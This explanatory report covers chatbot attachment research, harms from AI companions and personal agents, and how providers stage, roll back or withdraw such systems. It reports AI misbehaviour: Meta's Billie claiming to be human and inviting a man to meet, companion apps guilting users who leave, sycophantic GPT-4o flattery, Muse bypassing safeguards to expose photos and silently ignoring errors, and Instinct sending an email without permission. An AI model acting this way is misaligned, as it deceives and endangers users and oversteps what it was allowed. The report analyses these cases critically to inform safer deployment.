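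*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) is the best-known study of attachment, a four-week trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen conversation topics.

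On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but spent slightly less time with other people. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Voice users initially seemed less lonely and dependent than text users, but this advantage disappeared with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. These results are relevant to AI phone lines, because many people might expect an AI that speaks to create more attachment.

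The result about heavy use is weaker evidence than it may appear. The researchers assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the average change.

*Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,532 people that varied how much an AI sought a relationship with them. The researchers made the model warmer or cooler by adjusting its internal activity. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, while extremely relationship-seeking ones put people off. After a month of use, participants still wanted to continue, but their social and emotional health was no better.

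This combination is worrying when a company measures success by how often people come back. If the company tests different personalities for its AI and keeps the one that brings people back most, it may well choose the moderately affectionate one, even if nobody there wants customers to become attached.

People also act on what an AI tells them. The UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to an AI, some of them about their health, career or relationships. *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-Being* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reported that 75% of those who got advice later said they had followed it. After two to three weeks, they were no better off than people who had chatted about their hobbies. Participants talked to the AI only once, so attachment can't explain why so many followed its advice. No trial seems to have tested whether people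 who have confided in an assistant for months follow even more of its advice, including the bad advice.

At ChatGPT's present size, OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of heightened attachment would mean about 1.8 million people a week.

### "Big sis Billie"

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, told his wife he was going to New York to see a friend, who was in fact "Big sis Billie", a chatbot in Facebook Messenger. Meta had created an earlier version of the character in 2023 with the fashion model Kendall Jenner. Wongbandue had had a stroke years before, and had recently become confused and got lost in his own neighbourhood. On the way to the train, in the dark, he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later.

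Reuters published the story that August, after his family shared the messages. The chatbot, Billie, had flirted with him, repeatedly told him that she was real, and given him a street address and a door code. His wife and daughter tried to stop him from going, but they found the conversation only afterwards.

Billie's placement in Messenger was one of several features of the service that made the mistake easier. Her messages arrived in the same place as those from people's friends and relatives, and looked the same. An app that held only chatbots would have constantly reminded people that she was one.

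Her profile also had a blue check mark, which on Facebook normally means that Meta has confirmed who an account belongs to. Here it could truthfully have meant that the character was an official Meta product, but a confused man could easily have taken it as proof that Billie was a real woman.

Meta put the word "AI" under Billie's name and a notice at the top of the chat that AI had generated the messages. The notice scrolled out of sight as the conversation continued. More importantly, Billie told Wongbandue she was real, and many people will believe someone they trust over a small label. His daughter told Reuters that he might not have gone if Billie hadn't said this.

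Nobody can tell how much each feature contributed. Most people would have recognised Billie as a chatbot, but a service with a billion users will have many who are confused, very young or desperately lonely. Meta could have prevented the worst part with a simple rule that its chatbots never claim to be human or invite people to meet them. Reuters found that Meta's internal guidelines at the time had no such rule, and that Billie was still suggesting dates months after he died.

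Some American states have since passed laws on this. California requires operators of companion chatbots to state clearly that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The New York rule suits long sessions in an app but not texting, because someone who sends a few messages each morning and night may never have a conversation that lasts three hours. A reminder after a certain number of messages, or whenever the user asks if the AI is real, would work better.

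Reminders have limits, though. In *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 frequent chatbot users spent two weeks with a browser tool that marked problems in the replies they got, including flattery and claims to have human feelings. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in how they used chatbots. Browser tools also can't mark problems in text messages or phone calls. In persuasion research, labelling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to make it less persuasive.

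### Messages the AI sends first

People can usually limit an AI's influence by not talking to it, but this is harder when the AI starts the conversation. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training customizable chatbots to message users first and refer to earlier conversations. A chatbot could send such a message only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had sent at least five messages, and it had to stop if the user didn't answer the first follow-up.

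Those limits on spam are sensible and would stop a chatbot from pestering someone who had lost interest, but they do much less for someone who is too attached. A person who texts a character like Billie every day easily passes the five-message test and always answers, so the rule lets the chatbot send the most messages to the people who may need them least.

Companion apps have also tried to stop people from ending conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot replied manipulatively, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Some of those messages were angry, so a company that looked only at message counts would wrongly treat them as a sign of success.

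Personal agents have much better reasons to write first. The owner of a dot would want to know straight away that her dentist had cancelled Friday's appointment. A provider could permit messages prompted by events like this and ban those prompted only by how long she has been silent, such as "I've been thinking about you." It could check this automatically by making the agent record the event behind every message it starts.

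That rule needs an exception for people who ask for regular contact. An elderly man who lives alone may want an assistant to ring him each morning to check that he is all right, and it would be cruel to refuse because nothing had happened. He should be able to choose the time and stop the calls by saying so. The provider should not use the calls to sell him anything or persuade him of anything.

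## Limiting exposure during an early launch

A provider can limit exposure during an early launch through a staged rollout, releasing the system to a small group first and then to larger groups if no serious fault appears. For example, it can offer a morning call to a few hundred people who live alone before offering it to everyone who does. Exposure is the amount of contact people have with the system, and a provider can count it in users, messages or user-days. Ten people using an assistant for one day each add up to ten user-days, as does one person using it for ten days.

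### Ways to keep a launch small

Providers usually combine several limits.

| Limit | What it holds down | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff testing | Harm to customers before launch | Employees aren't typical users, and the system can still contact outsiders |
| Invitations | How quickly strangers join | Each new user may bring in more |
| Waiting list | How many people join each day, and which ones | The people who sign up are keen, and probably better with technology than average |
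| Paid plan | The number of users, and anonymous use | A popular plan can have tens of millions of subscribers |
| Country | The languages and laws involved at first | Emails and calls cross borders |
| Cap on turns or actions | How far one conversation or task can go wrong | The first action may be the harmful one |

Capping the number of actions per user can protect people as effectively as capping the number of users, because halving either number halves the expected failures.

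A provider can also block some actions completely. According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*, Anthropic's agent Duet won't trade securities or transfer money between accounts even if its user approves. Before it sends a message, pays for something, signs a document or deletes a file, Duet describes the action and waits for permission. Blocking an action protects better than asking permission, because it works even when the user approves requests without reading them.

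Limits on who can join also affect what the provider learns. OpenAI's Pro plans start at $100 a month, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. People who pay that much are unlikely to mistake a chatbot for a woman in New York, as Thongbue Wongbandue did. A fault that mainly hurts confused, lonely or very young people may not appear until the product becomes cheap or free and reaches many of them at once.

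Some limits have little to do with safety. Noah Shinn has said that Instinct restricts access because the company is still adding computing capacity, according to OKdiario's *Instinct, el asistente con IA al que le escribes por WhatsApp*. Such a limit protects people while it lasts, but it ends once the company has enough capacity, whether or not anyone has fixed the faults.

### How ordinary channels weaken the limits

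A cap on users works best for an app that only account holders can open. An AI on email, text or social media can also reach people who aren't counted as users.

If the AI answers anyone who writes to it, one tester who posts its phone number online can open a private test to the public within hours. Binding the number to an account prevents this, but group chats can still give other people access. If a mother adds Instinct to a chat with 24 other parents, all 25 people can give it instructions, though only she has an account.

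Invitations can spread quickly even when each person gets only a few. Suppose a company starts with 200 people, as Instinct did, and gives every new user five invitations. If people use them all, the next four rounds bring in 1,000, 5,000, 25,000 and 125,000 users. What matters is

new users per existing user = invitations per user × share that bring somebody in.

If each user brings in more than one new user on average, the service keeps growing until it runs out of interested people. With five invitations each, this happens when more than one invitation in five brings somebody in. If only one in ten does, each user brings in an average of 0.5 new users, and the original 200 people lead to a total of only about 400.

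Resale raises the share, because unwanted invitations go to people who want them. One person paid $300 on eBay for a place on Instinct, according to Huxiu's *一款免费的AI产品，靠什么支撑百亿美元估值？* (2026). OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025 with Sora 2, its video app. In 404 Media's *People Are Farming and Selling Sora 2 Invite Codes on eBay*, a reporter bought a code for $12, opened an account and immediately received four more codes. A seller could use one of the four to open another account, sell the other three and repeat. A company can stop this by letting only the first group of users invite others, or by choosing every new user itself.

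An AI's public posts reach people who never asked it anything. If one tester tags the AI under a popular post, a million readers can see its answer.

The biggest gap in limiting who can use an agent is that the agent can still contact people outside the test. If 10,000 testers each have an agent contact three outsiders a day, the agents make 900,000 contacts in a month. The provider may count only the 10,000 testers as participants, though most of the people involved don't know the test exists. Limiting the launch to the United States doesn't stop an American's agent from emailing a hotel in Lyon. OpenAI closes this gap for texting by allowing a dot to text only its owner.

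### How growth affects the cost of a fault

Suppose a fault occurs once per 100,000 user-days, and the provider notices it after three cases. On average, that takes 300,000 user-days. If the service starts with 10,000 users and doubles every three days, the number of users after t days is

10,000 × 2^(t/3),

and adding up all the days so far gives

user-days = 10,000 × (3 / ln 2) × (2^(t/3) − 1),

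where ln 2 is about 0.693. This reaches 300,000 after about nine days, when the service has 79,000 users. If the provider then takes two days to stop the fault, growth continues, and those two days add about 202,000 user-days and two more cases.

If the provider holds the service at 10,000 users, it needs 30 days to notice the fault. The two-day delay then adds only 20,000 user-days, or 0.2 cases.

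In both versions, three people suffer the fault before the provider notices it. The cap protects only the people who would have been affected after that, and it helps more when the provider is slow to act. If the repair took a week, the growing service would have about 14 further cases and the capped one 0.7.

The example also assumes that somebody reports every case. Many people won't report a problem, especially if they don't realize that anything went wrong. The next table shows what happens if only one case in ten leads to a report and the provider still needs three reports.

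| | Doubling every three days | Held at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every case reported: days until the third report | 9 | 30 |
| Users by then | 79,000 | 10,000 |
| Extra cases during a two-day delay | 2 | 0.2 |
| One case in ten reported: days until the third report | 18 | 300 |
| Users by then | 703,000 | 10,000 |
| Extra cases during a two-day delay | 18 | 0.2 |

A cap can be too tight to reveal a rare fault that people seldom report, because no company will wait 300 days to find it. Making faults easier to report is better than making the test bigger, because fewer people get hurt before the provider notices.

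These are averages. On the day when the expected number of cases reaches three, there is still a 42% chance that fewer than three have happened. For planning a stage, a more useful question is how long it must last to give a 95% chance of at least one case. By the rule of three, the answer in days is

3 / (users × failure rate per user-day).

For this fault, that is 300 days with 1,000 users, 30 days with 10,000, or 3 days with 100,000. A provider could therefore spend a month at each size, looking for faults about ten times rarer than at the last. Common faults would appear while the group was still small.

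But user-days aren't all alike, because people trust an agent with more over time. Huxiu reports that about 40% of Instinct's users link a credit card after roughly three weeks, and that the service grew 10% to 11% a day at its fastest. At 10% a day, only about 14% of users would have been there for three weeks, even if nobody had left. If people link a card only after that long, about 5% of all users would have done so. The provider could therefore accumulate many user-days without discovering a fault in payments, then see it affect many users at once a few weeks later. If the provider stops adding users for a month or two, it can learn much more about what experienced users will face.

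### Tay and Bing Chat

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Anyone could write to it and read its replies. Some users got it to post racist and sexist messages, often by telling it to repeat their words. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours, by which time it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, an average of about 100 a minute.

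A chatbot's clean record on one channel is weak evidence about its safety on another where attackers have an audience. Microsoft had some reason for confidence in Tay because Xiaoice, its similar chatbot in China, had apparently held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. If Tay's users had been like Xiaoice's, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about one major incident per 13 million conversations. But Tay's users included people who worked together to make it misbehave in public.

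A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. Tay got stuck in a loop, tweeting several times a second that somebody was too fast and should take a rest. The tweets mentioned Tay's own name, so they appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Testing on an account with no followers would have kept the tweets out of those feeds.

Microsoft launched Bing Chat behind a waiting list in February 2023, but the chatbot still behaved strangely in long conversations. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft found that conversations with 15 or more questions could confuse the model. On 17 February it limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day.

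The turn limit was a good temporary measure because it addressed the cause. Most people got their answer within five turns, so few lost much, and Microsoft raised the limit over the following months. Microsoft had apparently dropped the waiting list by mid-March, according to gHacks' *Meet Claude*, so the turn limit outlasted the limit on users.

A turn limit is harder to use in a text thread, which has no clear end. The provider could have the model start a new conversation after every 20 messages, but the user would still see one continuous thread. If she had written earlier that she wasn't free on Fridays, she would reasonably expect the assistant to know. The provider would have to tell her when a new conversation started, or carry over a short summary and risk carrying over the problem the limit was meant to prevent.

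### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows that a small test can fail even when it includes enough people. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write replies, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to improve memory and use fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable replies.

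The company checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

1. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
2. Experienced staff talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
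3. Safety tests looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
4. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. A few people had vague doubts about the update, but it had done well in automated tests and A/B tests, and managers decided to release it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, and Willison (2025) considered the company's biggest mistake to be trusting these results over its staff's impressions.

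The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because moving so much traffic too quickly could have caused new faults.

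About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 100 million used it on an average day, the four days from Friday to Tuesday amounted to 400 million user-days. Holding the update at 1% of users for those four days would have cut exposure to 4 million user-days, still more than enough to notice such a common fault. OpenAI expanded the update from a small test to all users in about a day, too fast for anyone to notice a developing problem and stop the rollout.

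But a longer test might not have helped if OpenAI had judged it the same way. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences and usage, and people often like being flattered, so the fault improved the scores that were supposed to reveal it. In the earlier example, a provider notices a fault after three cases, but someone whose assistant has just praised a terrible plan won't report it, and may give it a thumbs-up. Testers need to look specifically for harms that users enjoy, for example by checking whether the model still objects when a user says they have stopped taking their medication.

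OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even when they are hard to measure. It also planned to add an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which volunteers try a model and give feedback before others get it. It concluded that no launch is really small, which makes sense for a service where a change in tone affects hundreds of millions of people within days.

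### How the personal agents launched in 2026

The four companies took quite different routes to the public.

| Agent | First outside users | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Instinct | A private test from February | Invitations and a waiting list from August, still in place in late November |
| Muse | Everyone in the US, free, from 8 September | More than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada by 21 October |
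| Dots | Subscribers on expensive plans, from 29 September | Some Plus subscribers on 19 November, all of them from 2 December |
| Claude Duet | US subscribers from a waiting list, from 21 October | More people in waves |

Meta delayed Muse in April to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, a vice-president at Meta, said the extra work had allowed it to "hit the minimum bar we needed to", according to *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* in The Business Times. He didn't say how Meta measured this, so outsiders can't tell whether Muse met the bar.

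In the week of the launch, employees were still reporting serious problems. When one asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it bypassed its safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos. Another asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. Staff testing was finding faults, so the delay was a good decision, but these reports suggest that it should have been longer.

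The first public step was also large. Muse was downloaded more than 2.5 million times in two weeks, according to figures from the research company Sensor Tower cited by Inc. Russia. If an average of 500,000 people used Muse each day, the fault in the example would have occurred about five times a day from the start. Meta could have kept the US limit and added a waiting list, so that a smaller group used Muse before it opened to everyone in the US.

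Instinct grew from a smaller base, passing 100,000 users within weeks of opening to invitations that summer, according to Lebanon24's *من شركة ناشئة إلى تقييم 10 مليارات دولار.. ما قصة إنستنت؟*. Huxiu put its staff at 14 in October, which would be at least 7,000 users per employee, counting employees who didn't work on safety. About 40% of the team's effort was going into finding enough computing capacity.

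The wait to join was also short, between a few hours and two or three days according to HeadTopics' *Instinct KI als persönlicher Assistent*, so the waiting list can't have slowed the service's growth much. At 10% a day, the 100,000 users in mid-September would have grown to well over 100 million by the end of November, so growth must have slowed for some other reason. The company had published no updated count by 22 November.

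The restricted release revealed problems. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* reports that early users found the assistant easy to phish. It had also kept emails and sent one without permission. Discovering these problems with 100,000 users is much better than discovering them with 10 million. But the invitations kept spreading while the company was still dealing with the complaints.

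OpenAI's rollout of dots had more stages. A small number of Plus subscribers got access after seven weeks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026), and all Plus subscribers got it 13 days later. OpenAI hasn't given the size of the small test. If 100,000 people used dots on each of those 13 days and no fault appeared, OpenAI could rule out, with 95% confidence, faults more common than about one in 430,000 user-days. With 10 million daily users, a fault just below that limit would still happen about 23 times a day.

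Plus is a much weaker limit than it sounds, because ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, as iAfrica reported, and most of them presumably have the cheaper plans. OpenAI had also added models that dots could run on, made dots less likely to ask for permission the owner had already given, and temporarily raised the daily allowance, according to Gulf News' *From finding deals to tracking bills*. Because these changes overlapped, if complaints increase in December, it will be hard to tell whether the new users, new models, fewer permission requests or longer tasks are responsible. It would have been safer to add the users first and raise the allowance a few weeks later.

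Bonifacic reported that OpenAI still kept the texting feature for eligible Pro subscribers, a sensible way to separate the risk of the agent from the risk of the channel.

Anthropic has been the most cautious of the four with its personal agent. It decides who comes off Duet's waiting list and when, so access can't spread through user invitations. Applicants give their company, their type of phone and the work they want done, according to Engadget's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you*. Anthropic could use those answers to choose a varied group, though it's unclear whether it does. The company admits that Duet can misunderstand conversations and misjudge what is urgent. It is using the preview to find out how often people want to hear from the agent.

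Anthropic has expanded access to some products faster than others. Because it was worried about prompt injection, it released its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to a few trusted users in August 2025, then to the expensive Max plan in November and all paid plans in December (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Claudeの拡張機能「Claude for Chrome」を本格提供 ブラウザ操作にも対応* (2025)). But it extended Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, from the Max plan to the cheaper Pro plan in four days, according to its *Release notes* (2026). A four-day stage can reveal a crash, but probably not a fault that takes weeks of use to appear.

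### Who pays for learning from real use

Companies often argue that only real use reveals a system's faults. OpenAI made a version of this argument after the GPT-4o update, when it said that its tests couldn't predict every issue and that real use helps it find subtle ones. The argument is partly right, because nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask an agent to do, and a simulated inbox doesn't contain messages from an angry landlord or ten years of family history. Similarly, only people with busy days can tell developers how often Duet should interrupt them.

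But the companies didn't need real use to discover several of the faults in these launches. OpenAI's staff had noticed that the new GPT-4o felt wrong, and Meta's employees had reported security flaws in Muse before the public could download it. The argument justifies releasing a system that may have unknown faults, but it is a poor reason to release one with serious faults that testers have already found.

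It also supports a small release much better than a large one. The three cases in the example would take 30 days to appear in a service limited to 10,000 daily users, but only about 45 minutes in one with 10 million. A two-day delay in stopping the fault would then add 0.2 cases in the smaller service and 200 in the larger one. The provider of the larger service would find the fault sooner, but would learn little more about it from the extra cases than from the first three.

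Delaying a launch makes people who would benefit from an agent wait, and the company may lose them to a less careful rival. A month's delay could matter a great deal to a deaf person who needs help making phone calls. A provider can give such people early access without opening the service to everyone, and most others can do without an agent for another month.

Users choose to take part, and a label such as "research preview" warns them that the product is unfinished. Anthropic uses that label for features at an earlier stage than "beta", which it considers stable enough for regular use (*Available beta and research preview features*, 2026). But the label does not protect outsiders, who are exposed to the agent's mistakes without getting the help it gives its user.

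Some of the harm to outsiders is already visible. In October 2026, The Verge found that people could use Muse to hold items on The RealReal, a site for second-hand designer goods, by repeatedly adding them to a shopping cart. The shop had to change its defences against bots after the report, according to The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026). Meta's limits on who could use Muse did not protect The RealReal, because a single user could cause the problem.

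A provider could make an early launch much fairer by limiting its agents' contact with outsiders separately from the number of users. It could begin with agents that only draft messages, then let them write to people the user already knows, and allow calls to strangers last. Every message to an outsider could include a way to report a problem to the provider. At the moment, a receptionist who gets a muddled email from a patient's agent will probably complain to the patient, and the provider may never count the incident.

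## Correcting or withdrawing a system people already use

When a provider learns that its agents are sending muddled emails, it has to decide how much of the system to switch off. A broader shutdown protects more people from the fault, but it also takes the assistant away from more people for whom it was working.

| What the provider stops | How quickly it can work | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
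| One action | At once, if the action hasn't finished | Anything the agent has already sent, bought or deleted |
| One account | Seconds to minutes | The agent's earlier messages; the user may also open another account |
| One feature, such as phone calls | Minutes | Bookings and promises from earlier calls |
| One channel | Minutes | Copies of posts and messages; the fault may continue on other channels |
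| One model version | Minutes to a day | Memories that the faulty version saved |
| The whole service | Minutes | Half-finished tasks |

These times are rough estimates for a provider that built and tested each switch beforehand. The upper figure for a model version comes from OpenAI's rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which took about a day. A provider with no separate switch for phone calls has to build one during the emergency or turn off a larger part of the system.

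When the provider knows what is wrong, it makes sense to stop only the affected part of the system. For example, Meta could withdraw human callers from its Muse test without withdrawing Muse. If the cause is unknown, it is safer to stop too much at first and restore the unaffected parts later.

### What remains after a stop

Nobody can reliably recall an email once it has reached another company's server. Some messaging apps let a sender delete a message, but the recipient may have read it by then. A provider can hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, which would give an owner who notices a mistake straight away time to stop the email. The delay wouldn't help much with a fault that goes on for hours, like Grok's in July 2025.

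Deleting a public post doesn't remove screenshots or articles about it. A provider can change its assistant's memories, but it has to find the bad ones first. If a faulty version of a dot saved a 900-calorie diet as its owner's own plan, the repaired version would read the same note and plan the same meals. The provider could label every memory with the date and the model version that wrote it, then review or delete those from the faulty period.

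Stopping a task halfway can cause harm. Suppose the woman in Ohio has asked her dot to move her dentist's appointment from Thursday to Friday. The dot cancels Thursday, and OpenAI shuts down the service before it books Friday. She now has no appointment and may not know it. Letting the dot finish would be better if the fault is unrelated to bookings, but dangerous if an attacker controls the dot. In either case, ordinary software should send her a list of what the dot has done and what remains.

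If a provider closes its phone line while a caller is talking about suicide, the caller hears the assistant hang up. The provider could at least play a recorded message explaining that the line has closed and giving a crisis line's number, but transferring the caller to a person would be better.

### Every channel and every queued task

Agents often act long after someone asks them to. If an owner tells her dot on Monday to email the dentist on Thursday unless the practice has confirmed, the job waits in a queue until it falls due. Suppose that on Wednesday OpenAI finds a fault in the dots' emails and blocks new requests to send them. The system accepted Monday's request before the block, so the email still goes out on Thursday.

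The provider can prevent this by checking for a stop immediately before each action, as well as when the request arrives. Every email, text, post and call has to pass the same check, or the agent may respond to a block on email by texting the dentist instead. The provider also has to cancel messages that a gateway such as Linq has received but not yet sent.

The number of tasks that escape a stop is

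tasks per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect + tasks on channels that the stop misses.

If 10 million users each have two scheduled tasks a day, the agents carry out about 14,000 tasks a minute. If a command to stop them takes ten minutes to reach every server, about 140,000 more tasks run in the meantime. If the command also misses a channel that carries a tenth of the tasks, about 2 million tasks a day continue until somebody notices.

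Restarting the system after six hours is also risky, because 5 million tasks would be waiting and many would no longer make sense. A reminder to leave for the airport at noon is useless at five, and an agent might buy concert tickets that its owner has since bought herself. Each task should have an expiry time, and the agent should ask its owner before carrying out a delayed task that costs money or contacts somebody.

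### The Instinct outage

Instinct had a small version of this problem on 2 November 2026, when failed payments stopped its replies on WhatsApp. Users' messages still arrived, and Noah Shinn wrote that the company was following up with anyone who hadn't got an answer, The Indian Express reported.

Users can't easily tell an assistant that receives messages but can't answer them from one that is busy. Someone who asked the assistant at nine to book a restaurant table might have given up and phoned the restaurant at ten. If the assistant then worked through its backlog at noon, the user would have two bookings. There is no report that this happened, and following up was right, but a follow-up should begin by asking whether the person still wants the task done.

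Shinn's post covered only replies on WhatsApp, so it is unclear whether Instinct continued tasks it had already started. An agent that can act but can't report is worse than one that is completely off, because its owner can't see mistakes or tell the agent to stop. As soon as replies fail, a provider could pause any task that might need the owner's approval and send a notice by SMS or email. Shinn promised to keep users informed of future problems.

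### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

Users may not want the provider to withdraw a faulty version, especially if they have become attached to it. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. The company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

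GPT-4o returned only for paying subscribers. Some had grown attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), which called its style complacent and people-pleasing. OpenAI (2026) also explained that subscribers had said they needed time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o again on 13 February. It argued that newer models now had better personalities and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also wanted to focus on the models most people used. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users reacted by building their own versions.

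The 0.1% figure probably makes the group look less significant than it was. OpenAI may have counted all its users, most of whom couldn't choose GPT-4o because they didn't pay. In that case, if one user in 20 paid, the group would be 2% of those who had the choice. For a service with 500 million daily users, 0.1% would be half a million people.

This time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular jobs, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could use the model through OpenAI's programming interface even after that. This continued access is fine for an old product, but it would have been a serious gap if OpenAI had withdrawn the model as dangerous.

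The first attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT is decent evidence that users' attachment to a model can delay its withdrawal. Their objections kept it available for about six more months, and the warmth they wanted back was close to the flattery that had caused trouble in April 2025. But some users objected because their work depended on the model, which had been removed without warning. The second removal, with two weeks' notice and better substitutes, succeeded.

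This case is weaker evidence about unsafe versions, because OpenAI didn't give safety as its reason for either removal. A company that removes a model only to simplify its menu can easily change its mind. When OpenAI decided that a version of GPT-4o was faulty, it rolled that version back within days, even though users had rated it well. But the version had been public too briefly for many people to become attached to it. A proper test would need a model that people had confided in for a year before its provider found it to be harmful.

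In that situation, the provider should still withdraw the model quickly, but losing it overnight could badly hurt the users most attached to it. The provider could keep their conversations and memories, explain what had changed and why, and offer human support to people who seemed distressed. OpenAI already moves old GPT-4o conversations to newer models. A text thread has no menu of models, so a provider could make the same change there without anyone choosing it. That makes withdrawal easier, but users who notice that their assistant suddenly sounds colder deserve an explanation.

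### WhatsApp's ban on rival assistants

A platform can also switch off an assistant without the provider's consent. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the rules of WhatsApp's business interface to ban general-purpose AI assistants other than its own, though companies could still use AI for customer service. According to the terms 9to5Mac published, the ban covered AI providers and similar technologies "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion".

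OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) reports that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. They had to link a ChatGPT account by 15 January 2026 to keep their conversations. WhatsApp offered no way to export those chats, so anyone who missed the deadline could no longer move them to ChatGPT automatically. Three months was reasonable notice, but many of these people may have chosen WhatsApp to avoid needing an account.

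Competition authorities in Italy and Brazil won exemptions for users there before the European Commission acted, according to *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026). The Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. On 4 March 2026, Meta let rival assistants return for a fee. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* put the fee at €0.049 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. At 20 replies a day, one user would cost the provider €29 to €79 a month, more than the price of ChatGPT Plus.

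The Commission concluded that the fee amounted to another ban. On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its yearly revenue if it disobeys. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. The Commission has found only that Meta appears to have broken competition law.

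ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July, but only in the European Economic Area, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe after EU forces Meta* (2026). This was fast for an antitrust case, since Kirkwood cites an average of almost four years for an investigation. Even so, European users had been unable to use ChatGPT on WhatsApp for about six months.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, from MLex, reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet, and the main investigation is still open.

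Meta has a fair point about cost. It complained that the order lets OpenAI and other huge companies use a paid product for free at the expense of European businesses (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). That complaint may have become stronger since then because, according to Meta's pricing rules, it resumed charging all businesses for ordinary replies on 1 October 2026. If that applies in Europe, a small hotel has to pay for messages that ChatGPT gets for free. A fee that covered the cost of carrying messages and applied equally to everyone would be easier to defend than a ban or free access.

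Competition law often treats a company more strictly when it withdraws access it has already given than when it refuses access from the start, as Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* (2026) explains. This protects companies that built a service around WhatsApp, but it may also make other platforms reluctant to grant access at all.

### Reports of banned Instinct users

A platform can also ban individual users. On 31 October 2026, Atharva Padhye posted that WhatsApp had banned his account right after he signed up for Instinct. His screenshot showed a notice that his recent activity broke the terms of service and that he couldn't request a review, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Several other Instinct users reported bans around the same time. WhatsApp restricts unauthorized automation, but NDTV Profit found no evidence that WhatsApp had applied those rules to Instinct's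 users. The failed payments that stopped Instinct's replies two days later don't explain the bans either.

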